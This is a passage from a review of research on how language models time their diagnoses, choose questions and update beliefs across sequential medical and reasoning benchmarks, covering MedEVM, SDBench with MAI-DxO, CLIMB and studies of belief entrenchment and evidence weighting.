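In the last of the four experiments, Feng and colleagues inserted an invented observation that favoured a particular wrong candidate. In the fungus-ball case, it was an ear pressure test result that suggested fluid from poor ventilation. Each observation had a weak and a strong version. The three models that had marked the boundaries agreed that the original decisive finding still settled the diagnosis in 553 cases, and Feng and colleagues picked 318 of these by hand.

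When the observation came early in the case, the strong version lowered accuracy more than the weak one in every model. The extra loss was largest for Qwen3.6-27B, at 26.7 percentage points, and smallest for Qwen3-8B, at 1.0 point, because Qwen3-8B usually answered so early that little could change. The other seven models lost between 7.2 and 25.1 points more with the strong version. These figures don't include any accuracy lost with the weak version.

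The models were right to raise the probability of a wrong diagnosis temporarily when they saw strong evidence for it, and they raised it by 11.1 to 24.6 points more than when the evidence was weak. That evidence should no longer matter once the decisive finding has ruled the diagnosis out. But after all the evidence was in, the wrong diagnosis's probability was still 4.4 to 12.5 points higher when the misleading evidence had been strong. Feng and colleagues took these readings in conversations where the model had not submitted anything, so the error came from giving the misleading evidence too much weight or the decisive finding too little, rather than from defending an earlier answer.

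For most models, the loss of accuracy was much larger than this leftover effect, which was 8.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B, for example. The likely reason is early submission, since a model that submits while the wrong candidate is ahead cannot change its answer, even if later evidence would have corrected its beliefs.

### Reasoning mode

Feng and colleagues let seven of the nine models think before each decision, with the same cases and the same stopping rule, and found that the models waited less sensibly than they did without thinking. Accuracy in the table is the share of submitted diagnoses that were right.

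| Model | Premature, reasoning off | Premature, reasoning on | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 99.7% | 30.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 99.6% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

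The smaller Qwen3 models barely beat chance, since random guessing among ten candidates would be right 10% of the time. Even with two turns of leeway, 85.5% to 98.4% of cases were still premature.

The Qwen models also looked extremely confident, with the leading diagnosis ahead of the next by more than 99 points on average. This figure probably exaggerates their certainty. When a model was in reasoning mode, Feng and colleagues read the probabilities after it had written out its reasoning. If that reasoning ends by choosing candidate C, the letter C will almost certainly come next, even if the argument for it was tentative.

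The test format may contribute to the early answers. The prompt describes the task as choosing from a closed list rather than a real clinical workup, and tells the model to answer once it can exclude the alternatives with adequate confidence. It also shows the candidates before any evidence, an arrangement that led to early answers in experiments by Fang and colleagues. A model that reasons through ten named diseases at every turn may convince itself of one, and it has many chances to do so. Over 20 turns, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rise from 24.6% to 97.3% would require its chance of answering at each turn to increase from about 1.4% to about 17%. That is a large increase, but the model would still wait at most turns.

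Since both modes used the same list and the same rule, the format can't by itself explain the difference. At most, it could make reasoning more harmful than it would be elsewhere. Results from other tests are mixed. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents two-step factual questions with no candidate answers, and a search tool deliberately broken to return irrelevant paragraphs. Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of the questions with reasoning on and 11% with it off. Giving up on a broken tool is sensible, but when the tool recovered after two failures, the model with reasoning on still answered 47% of the questions before seeing any real result.

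*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that turning reasoning on had almost no effect, changing five models' scores by between −1.4 and +2.6 points on one part of its benchmark. That part asks for an action, such as a plan to quarantine a batch of medicine, before formal conditions set earlier have been met. The conditions are explicit, and the model faces the decisive request once, at the end of a long conversation. Reasoning budgets also made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the psychiatric notes, which come in at most five sections.

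The harm seems greatest when a model has to decide repeatedly whether to stop. It may also be specific to certain models. All seven models in the MedEVM comparison come from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the clearest outside support comes from Qwen3-32B, one of the same seven. An obvious next test is to rerun MedEVM in both modes without the list of candidates.

### Waiting too long

Feng and colleagues report two sets of runs without a scaffold, with quite different results. In the main experiments described so far, Kimi-K2.6 was premature in 17.0% of cases and left 30.9% unanswered. In the baseline runs for their scaffold, EVD-Harness, the same model was premature in 49.6% of the same 1,050 cases and left 5.3% unanswered. Qwen3.8-27B was premature in 36.6% of cases in the main experiments and 50.2% in the scaffold baseline. The gap is a reason not to mix figures from the two sets in one comparison,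 and not to describe any of these models as hasty or cautious by nature.

Claude Opus 4.8 appears only in the scaffold baseline. It submitted prematurely in 11.3% of cases and at the boundary in 24.7%, and left 59.8% unanswered. Its accuracy over all cases was therefore only 34.2%, although about 85% of the diagnoses it submitted were right. The same model had helped mark the boundaries. Given the whole sequence and told to find the sufficient turn, it had picked the agreed one in every case included in the benchmark. It usually passed that turn without submitting a diagnosis when the evidence came one item at a time.

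Much of this seems to come from the set-up. The prompt leaves out the number of items and the rule that an unanswered case counts as wrong. On average only about four items follow the boundary, so a model that waits for a little more confirmation can easily run out of evidence without warning.

Such details had a large effect in a smaller test on 200 cases. Feng and colleagues kept all the patient evidence but showed the model only its two most recent actions instead of the full list. Claude's unanswered share fell from 56.0% to 36.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 39.5% to 1.0%. A long record of earlier waits apparently makes another wait more likely. DeepSeek's accuracy rose by only 4 points, so most of its extra answers were probably wrong. When Feng and colleagues also changed the reply format and how the program processed replies, Claude's unanswered share dropped to 12.5% and its accuracy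 reached 75.0%, twice the original 37.5%, without any added medical knowledge. However, its premature submissions also increased, to 28.5% of cases.

Waiting too long is also a problem outside medicine. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026), which gives agents a structured record of their hypotheses for multi-step questions, uses the term "over-verification" for agents that kept collecting confirmation after they could have worked out the answer, until they ran out of turns.

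In a related failure, agents with the broken search tool recognised that their searches were useless but kept searching. The seven agents that Zhang and colleagues tested judged the tool's results useless at least 97% of the time, yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one unprompted. When the scaffold forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

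Zhang and colleagues also tried telling the agents how many actions they had left and that an unanswered question counted as wrong. The smaller models then did answer, but mostly on the last permitted action. When the limit doubled from eight actions to sixteen, they moved their answers to the sixteenth and got no more of them right.

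## Diagnosis when the model chooses the questions and tests

MINT and MedEVM presented findings in a fixed order, so a model could miss one only by answering before it appeared. In an ordinary consultation, the doctor has to choose what to ask. A doctor who suspects one disease will mostly ask about that disease, and can gather a lot of evidence without coming across the finding that points to another. CRAFT-MD, a 2025 benchmark of older models, found that models diagnose less accurately when they interview a patient than when they read the complete case.

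### How SDBench works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SDBench, a benchmark built from 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive. The doctor, who may be a person or a model, starts with a two- or three-sentence summary of the case. At each turn, the doctor can ask questions, order specific tests or give a final diagnosis.

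A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file, including the diagnosis, and reveals only what the doctor asks for. It refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. Doctors often order tests that are not in the published case. In early trials the gatekeeper replied that such results were not available, but this showed doctors that they had left the expected path. It now invents a result that fits the rest of the case, and the doctor cannot tell which results are invented.

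Another model, the judge, compares the doctor's diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The cost of a case is the total price of its tests, mostly taken from a large American health system's price list, plus $300 for each visit. Consecutive questions count as one visit.

SDBench measures whether the doctor found the right diagnosis and how much the search cost. It does not mark when the evidence becomes sufficient, so it cannot be used to classify an answer as premature.

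### Physicians and models on the same cases

The table gives the main results from 2025. MAI-DxO is Microsoft's scaffold for diagnosis, here running OpenAI's o3 model.

| Doctor | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

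The 21 physicians worked under conditions that probably lowered their scores. All were generalists, although patients like these would normally end up with specialists. They could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the published cases are online. Nori and colleagues also asked them to complete as many cases as they could, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The most accurate physician reached 41%. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304. This difference did not favour the models, because they tended to do better on those 56.

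Models that spent more tended to be more accurate. Nori and colleagues suggest that weaker models considered too few diagnoses, so they never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the right one. That is plausible, but stronger models also know more medicine, and the correlation does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### The five roles in MAI-DxO

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would add little, and Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is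 consistent. The panel then asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis.

In one published transcript, the patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue around her heart, kidneys and major blood vessels. The panel's ranked list first put IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder) ahead of Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare blood disorder) and lymphoma. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester disease. The panel ordered a cheap blood test for IgG4, which came back normal, and IgG4-related disease dropped to third place. The panel then ordered a biopsy, leg X-rays and a genetic test, which together pointed to Erdheim-Chester disease, the correct diagnosis.

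The gatekeeper had invented the IgG4 result, along with the X-rays and most of the biopsy report. Since it had access to the diagnosis, these invented findings could have steered the panel towards the right answer. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's replies. The physicians found none that gave away the diagnosis, but a reply can hint at it without giving it away.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, used 27,489 emergency admissions to test whether simulated laboratory results hint at the diagnosis when the simulator knows it. They generated results with and without telling the simulator the diagnosis, then measured how well a classifier trained on real results could recover the diagnosis from each set. Telling the simulator made almost no difference, at most 1.4 percentage points. This is reassuring about blood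 tests, but the study used smaller models and ordinary hospital patients, and did not test invented biopsies.

They found a bigger problem in the case summaries that the doctor reads at the start. Four language models identified the right diagnosis group, out of 50, for 25.4% of patients when they read what the hospital had recorded on arrival, and for 39.7% when they read a summary written afterwards in the style of a diagnostic benchmark. Removing the names of diseases did not shrink the gap. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because the arrival records lacked the history that the emergency doctor would have taken. SDBench's opening summaries are much shorter, but their writers also knew the diagnosis. The woman's summary already included the thickened tissue seen on her scans, which rules out most causes of breathlessness.

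### The hand-sanitizer case

The main evidence that MAI-DxO reduces anchoring comes from cases where it disagreed with o3 used on its own. In one, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitizer. o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431.

In the first round, MAI-DxO's Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility that, given the timing, the patient had been exposed to a toxin in the hospital. Before ordering any tests, the panel asked him about hand sanitizer, and he admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols showed raised acetone, which confirmed the diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

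In this case o3 kept testing instead of stopping early. Its mistake was to choose a scan and an EEG, which could not reveal what the man had drunk. The cheapest useful step was a question, but only someone who had considered poisoning by something in the hospital would have had reason to ask it.

The case illustrates the benefit of starting with a broader list of possible diagnoses. It is less informative about Dr. Challenger, because the decisive idea came from Dr. Hypothesis in the first round, when there was hardly a leading diagnosis to challenge.

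It is also one selected case. Nori and colleagues read cases in which the two systems disagreed and concluded that o3 seemed to anchor on its first impressions, while MAI-DxO often looked for evidence against its own leading diagnosis. They do not report how many cases they read or how often they saw this pattern. Someone who knows which system diagnosed each case correctly may also be too quick to see anchoring in the incorrect diagnoses.

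No experiment removes Dr. Challenger while keeping the other roles. The versions of MAI-DxO that Nori and colleagues compared differ in budget, number of panels and whether they can order tests. MAI-DxO also differs from o3 alone in ways unrelated to the challenger. In the transcript, for example, the scaffold responded to the first diagnosis by asking whether the panel was sure and whether another test could rule that diagnosis out. The prompt for o3 alone has no such step.

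With the scaffold, o3's overall accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points, or about ten of the 304 cases, but this gain was not statistically significant unless several panels worked in parallel. Costs fell significantly, though Dr. Stewardship could account for much of that. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across models was 11 points. The scaffold as a whole therefore probably helps, especially with weaker models, but the challenger's contribution is unknown.

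### Later results and outside tests

Microsoft published a newer evaluation in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83% on SDBench and 80% on a separate set of emergency department cases, and a hospital study is planned. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, compared with four times as accurate in the 2025 paper. Since MAI-DxO's score barely changed, the physicians presumably did much better this time. The physician Yusuf Yesil, in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026), attributes most of the performance to the underlying models, which is consistent with the small gain for o3.

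The closest thing to an independent test of MAI-DxO comes from the developers of a rival system. *GraphDx* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO improved the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 on cases from medical exam questions, but did badly with the smaller Llama-3.3. On real hospital records, its tests cost $1,497 with DeepSeek-V3, compared with $340 for GraphDx. These results suggest that the savings seen with o3 depend on the model, but they do not overturn Microsoft's results, because the cases and models were different and the developers had an interest in the outcome.

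In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) examined how much models ask by giving 32 of them 20 complex blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to long-term treatment. In each round, models could request one item of information at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall.

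Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, often missing the genetic results that determine treatment. Models that obtained more information scored higher (correlation 0.69). All 32 models did worse at weighing alternative diagnoses (43.6% on average) than at naming the right one (66.6%). A researcher at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, described a similar weakness in another 2026 study, saying that models name the final diagnosis well from complete data but struggle at the open-ended start of a case.

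Braitsch and colleagues attribute much of this to anchoring, premature closure and ending the search too soon, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the third round, 65.6% of the diagnoses that were not fully correct in the first round were still not fully correct. However, the third round required a more precise answer, such as the genetic subtype of a leukaemia, so a model could update sensibly and still miss full marks. About half of the diagnoses that started out correct lost full marks for the same reason. The researchers found cognitive biases and process errors in the models' written reasoning in only 8.8% of the 1,008 samples. The newer Claude models mostly recovered from initial errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its errors, whereas Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

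A model can ask many questions and still take a poor history. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues, 2026), a neurosurgeon played the patient in ten cases of stroke and related conditions, and models could ask up to 20 questions. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 87.4%, and the average score rose from 48.7% for the models tested in October 2025 to 69.5% for those tested in June 2026. Models that asked more questions generally took better histories, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which asked few, seemed to settle on a diagnosis too early. But Kimi K2.6 averaged 16.5 questions and earned only 52.5% of the marks for history-taking.

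### Do models know what they are missing?

To choose a good question, a model must recognise that it lacks information and work out which information would settle the matter. Huang and colleagues tested these abilities separately in MT-InfoSeek, the benchmark of mostly rule-based problems described earlier.

They measure how much information is missing by k, the smallest number of unknown facts guaranteed to settle the answer. Suppose an animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers always identifies it, but knowing only two of these facts does not, so k is 3. Fewer facts can be enough in some cases, because an animal with gills must be the shark.

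In the logic problems, models almost always noticed that something was missing, judging a problem complete in only 0.6% of cases. But they underestimated how much was missing. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. They also had trouble choosing which facts to ask for. With two missing, no model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems, and telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. The models answered correctly when Huang and colleagues supplied the missing facts, so the difficulty was in working out what to ask.

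When the first question missed but the second found a relevant fact, models ended with sufficient information nearly as often as when the first question found one. Models also did better when they spread a fixed number of questions over several turns, since they could use each answer to choose the next question. On the 56 most recent SDBench cases, MAI-DxO reached 83.9% accuracy whether it ordered tests one at a time or in batches, but ordering them one at a time cut the average cost from $5,084 to $3,991.

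In medical problems built from clinical guidelines, models were also less accurate when they asked questions in the wrong order, even if they eventually obtained every fact they needed. Order matters because, for example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next. In 20 Questions, models quickly narrowed the possibilities to a few similar objects but then struggled to tell them apart. Doctors face the same difficulty when the remaining diagnoses share most of their symptoms.

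### Patients with two conditions

All of these tests assume a single correct diagnosis. Real patients often have several conditions, and a doctor who settles on one can miss another without being wrong about the first. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built synthetic patients with one to four conditions by merging the findings for each condition. The model being tested interviews the patient, played by another language model, and may ask up to 20 questions before picking all of the patient's conditions from a list. The model is told in its prompt that the patient may have several diseases and that it should not stop after finding one.

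None of the six models named exactly the right set of diagnoses in more than 10% of interviews. One extra diagnosis makes an answer wrong by this measure, and the models often added extra diagnoses even for patients with a single disease. Kesmen and colleagues ran the models with reasoning mode off or at its lowest setting, so the figures may differ when it is fully on.

Kesmen and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment to see what happens to the second disease when a patient has two. They created 195 simulated patients, each with two equally severe diseases, and had GPT-5.6 interview each patient twice. One interview opened with three findings of the first disease, and the other with three findings of the second. Nothing else about the patient changed, so any difference between the two interviews must come from the opening or from chance variation between runs.

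In 65% of interviews, GPT-5.6 named the disease that opened the interview, and in 32% it named the other one. It named only the opening disease in 47% of interviews and both in 17%. Gemma-4, a smaller model from Google, showed the same pattern less strongly, naming the opening disease in 58% of interviews and the other in 41%.

### Why exclusive diagnoses lose the second disease

Treating diagnoses as mutually exclusive would produce this result. Suppose a patient has both influenza and an ear infection, and the first findings suggest influenza with 95% probability. If the doctor assumes that exactly one disease is present, the probabilities must add up to 100%, which leaves at most 5% for the ear infection. If later findings raise the ear infection to 60%, influenza must drop to 40% or less. A doctor who names only diseases above 50% would therefore never name both.

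The correct method gives each disease its own probability of being present, so influenza can stay at 95% while the ear infection rises to 60%. One diagnosis can still weaken the evidence for the other when both diseases cause the same symptom. Once influenza explains a fever, the fever should count for less as evidence of an ear infection, but discharge from the ear should not lower the probability of influenza.

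The assumption also affects which questions seem worth asking. One can measure a doctor's uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With 49 equally likely diseases, the number in one of the two sources for CLIMB, it is about 5.6 bits. Once a single disease has 95%, the uncertainty is at most

h(0.05) + 0.05 × log₂(48) ≈ 0.29 + 0.28 = 0.57 bits

where h(0.05) is the uncertainty about whether the leading disease is the right one, and the other term is the uncertainty about which disease it is if not. No question can be expected to remove more uncertainty than there is. At 99%, the limit is about 0.14 bits. By the value-of-information reasoning set out earlier, such a doctor has little reason to ask about the ear, and so may never obtain the finding that would reveal the second disease.

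It is less certain that GPT-5.6 works this way. Kesmen and colleagues tested whether adding a second disease made the model more likely to miss the first. With the full record, the second disease raised the model's miss rate by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a statistical classifier that judges each disease separately, but this difference could be due to chance. With a smaller set of well-chosen findings, the increases were 11.3 and 2.4 points, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference. So the two diseases seem to interfere with each other in the model's judgement.

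In another experiment, GPT-5.6 named the second disease in 51% of interviews when the opening included two symptoms shared by both diseases, compared with 37% when it included two that belonged only to the first. A doctor who treats the diseases as mutually exclusive would respond this way, but Kesmen and colleagues point out that a doctor who judges each disease separately would too. GPT-5.6 also listed two or more diseases for many patients who had only one, which is hard to reconcile with a strict belief that only one can be present. Mutual exclusivity is therefore a good explanation of how a second disease can be missed, but it hasn't been established that the model reasons this way.

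### Poor questions and poor reading

A model that misses the second disease may have failed to ask about it, or may have had the evidence and misread it. Kesmen and colleagues separated these two errors using patients who had one or two of seven respiratory diseases, with questions chosen from a fixed list of 49. For comparison, they trained a decision tree that always picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. They then gave GPT-5.6 and a statistical classifier the same sets of answers to interpret. The table covers the patients with two diseases.

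| Answers supplied | GPT-5.6: exact pair | GPT-5.6: diseases found | Classifier: exact pair | Classifier: diseases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those GPT-5.6 asked for | 13.7% | 61.0% | 45.8% | 77.1% |
| Those the tree asked for | 23.2% | 65.2% | 73.2% | 90.5% |
| The full record | 26.2% | 78.0% | 78.6% | 94.0% |

GPT-5.6's questions were clearly worse than the tree's. The classifier did much better with the answers to the tree's questions, even though the tree asked an average of 7.5 questions and GPT-5.6 nearly always asked all 20. Over the same number of questions, each of the tree's questions gained about twice as much information as each of GPT-5.6's.

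But GPT-5.6 also interpreted the evidence poorly. With the full record, it found 78% of the diseases but named the exact pair only 26.2% of the time, largely because it added wrong diagnoses. The classifier had trained on thousands of patients from the same generator and could learn that none had more than two diseases, so its scores are not a fair target for GPT-5.6. Comparing scores within each column is fairer, and both GPT-5.6 and the classifier improved with better evidence.

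Making GPT-5.6 ask more questions did not improve the overall match between its diagnoses and the patient's true conditions. In ordinary interviews, it stopped after a median of seven questions. Kesmen and colleagues forced it to continue up to 20 and, after each answer, had a separate copy of the model list the diagnoses supported by the evidence so far. For patients with two diseases, the final lists contained 1.3 correct diagnoses on average, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

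## How beliefs move after the first answer

In MINT, the commercial models corrected a wrong first diagnosis 10.6 times as often as they replaced a right one with a wrong one, so models can revise their answers when more findings arrive. The ratio does not show whether they revise appropriately, because a model can revise too little, too much or in response to the wrong findings and still finish with more right answers than it started with.

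### Beliefs that drift the way they lean

Bayes' rule limits how a belief can move. In the worked example with hypotheses A, B and C, the second test either lowers A from 0.625 to 0.294 or raises it to 0.714, but the average, weighted by the chance of each result, stays at 0.625:

0.2125 × 0.294 + 0.7875 × 0.714 = 0.625

A Bayesian's expected posterior equals the prior. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Someone who expected to be more confident in a hypothesis tomorrow would already have a reason to be more confident today. The belief will change, but its current value does not predict the average direction of the change.

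He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a test for belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update towards what one already believes, whatever the evidence. For many questions, they record the model's belief before some reasoning, b, and the change afterwards, Δb. They then fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error

The Martingale Score, M, is the fitted slope:

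M = Σ (Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σ (bᵢ − mean b)²

Suppose a model gives each claim in one group a probability of 0.8 and each claim in another group 0.2. After more reasoning, the first group averages 0.83 and the second 0.17. The changes are +0.03 and −0.03, which differ by 0.06, and the starting beliefs differ by 0.6, so the score is 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.1. A Bayesian would score zero, and a model whose beliefs moved back towards the middle would have a negative score.

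He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed in each reasoning step on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people who rated small samples agreed fairly well with it (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72).

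When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, with averages of 0.103 for opinions, 0.086 for papers and 0.037 for forecasts. The highest scores came from debates between two copies of a model about whether to accept a paper, which averaged about 0.14 and reached 0.25 for Llama 4 Maverick. In debates about forecasts, however, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed reliably from zero. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.082 when the prompt told them to favour their prior belief.

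These scores apply to a single step, so even small ones can add up over several steps. If every step had a score of 0.1 and beliefs moved away from 0.5, a belief of 0.7 would reach about 0.82 after five steps. At the average score for forecasting, it would reach only 0.74.

A positive score does not always mean entrenchment. The martingale property describes the reasoner's own expectations, and it holds across a set of real questions only if the first beliefs are well calibrated. A model that starts at 0.6 on claims that are true 80% of the time should move upwards as it reasons further. On the forecasting questions, He et al. found that set-ups with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions, the opposite of what one would expect if the drift were correcting underconfident first guesses. They did not find the same relationship for the papers. Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings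 can't explain the positive scores, because a first rating that is too high by chance makes the next change look like a fall, which lowers the score.

The models in this study received no new facts between steps. The drift came from their own reasoning, so it does not show how they would respond to a new test result.

### How large an update should be

Measuring a response to new evidence requires a scale on which the same finding counts equally wherever the belief started. Probability is a poor scale for this. A finding that is four times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false moves a belief from 0.5 to 0.8, but from 0.8 only to 0.94. In odds, both moves are a multiplication by four, so they are the same size on a logarithmic scale. The usual unit is the deciban:

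update in decibans = 10 × log₁₀ (new odds / old odds)

Both moves are 6 decibans, and 10 decibans multiply the odds by ten.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used this scale on biological hypotheses, such as that a particular drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. A real experiment had tested each hypothesis, but the model saw only results from related experiments, up to 16 of them. It gave its probability for the hypothesis as the results accumulated.

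Nobody knows the exact Bayesian update for such evidence, so Igoe and colleagues checked the updates against the outcomes. If a model raises a group of hypotheses by 10 decibans, their odds of being true should be ten times those of similar hypotheses it left alone. The slope β is the number of decibans by which the real odds differ for each deciban of update. A slope of 1 is correct, a slope below 1 means the model overreacts, and a slope above 1 means it underreacts. The investigator in the worked example who gave finding 2 half its proper weight would have a slope of 2.

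Every model overreacted. The slope, β, was 0.13 for Qwen3-30B without reasoning, so when the model multiplied the odds by ten (10 decibans), only a factor of about 1.35 (1.3 decibans) was warranted. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89, the slope for a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues had trained to give accurate probabilities. Some of this overreaction may be noise, because random jumps in a model's stated probabilities predict nothing and lower β.

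On average, all the models adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, up for supporting results and down for refuting ones. In the drug experiments, however, they gave too little weight to results for other drugs that work by the same mechanism. All but the specially trained models also gave too much weight to summaries of activity across the whole genome, which bear only indirectly on one gene.

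Another trained version of the model made the most accurate final predictions, but its updates were still poorly sized, with a slope of only 0.41. It also had the strongest primacy bias among the trained versions, meaning it gave extra weight to early results. This bias was about 1 deciban, which is small compared with the general overreaction.

### An estimate and the evidence behind it

Two investigators with the same belief can be right to react differently to the next finding. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both give the next head a probability of 0.5. If the next toss is a head, the first should raise that probability to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. They call the current prediction the content of a belief. The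 belief's weight is the number of new observations it is worth, here 2 or 40.

To measure weight, they gave a model some old tosses, of which a share π were heads, followed by m new ones, of which a share κ were heads. They varied both shares and fitted

final estimate = c + a × π + S × κ

The weight is w = m × a / S. For a Bayesian who has seen 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the old tosses together count four times as much as the new ones, so a / S = 4 and w = 16 × 4 = 64.

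The models saw the old tosses either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary of the counts. Both forms contain the same evidence about the coin, so a model should give 64 old tosses the weight of 64 tosses in either form. Across nine open models, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 tosses for the record and from 9 to 151 for the summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the small ones. In the three smallest models, raising the number of tosses in the summary from 8 to 64 multiplied the weight by only 0.7 to 3.5, when it should have multiplied it by eight.

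Li and colleagues also paired records and summaries that had led a model to the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they could test this way, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved further, by a factor of 2.5.

They suggest that models do not keep a count of the evidence behind an answer and have to recover it from the text each time. Their results with reasoning support this. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were given as a summary or a record. Of three commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only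 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

Agents often work from summaries of what they have found. If a summary records only that hypothesis A has a probability of 0.6, the agent can't tell whether that figure rests on one weak clue or twenty solid ones. Even if the summary includes this information, it may not help unless the model uses it. As a result, the agent might hold on to A for too long or drop it too easily.

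### The same trial in a different order

In MedEVM, shuffling the findings hardly changed the probabilities models gave after seeing them all. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, found a less reassuring result in simulated court decisions. They split the evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into pieces and revealed them over three rounds. After each round, a model acting as the court chose to convict or acquit. One condition put the most incriminating evidence first, and the other reversed the order.

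All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a primacy bias, but the most striking figures make it look larger than it is. With the Bayesian prompt, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of cases when the incriminating evidence came first and 21.9% when it came later. These rates are from the first round, when the evidence heard so far differed between the two conditions and the verdicts should have differed too. Only the last round, when the model has heard the same evidence in both conditions, tests the effect of order. Conviction rates also fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, so the models did respond to later evidence.

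The court also chose a verdict in every round, so an order effect could come from giving early evidence too much weight or from sticking to an early verdict.

### When a model sees its own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated these two causes by hiding the model's own answer from it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and calculated its confidence from its output probabilities. They then asked again, adding advice from a fictitious second language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blanked out. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the others a row of x's replaced it. Unlike a person, the model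 could not remember its first answer once it was removed from the text.

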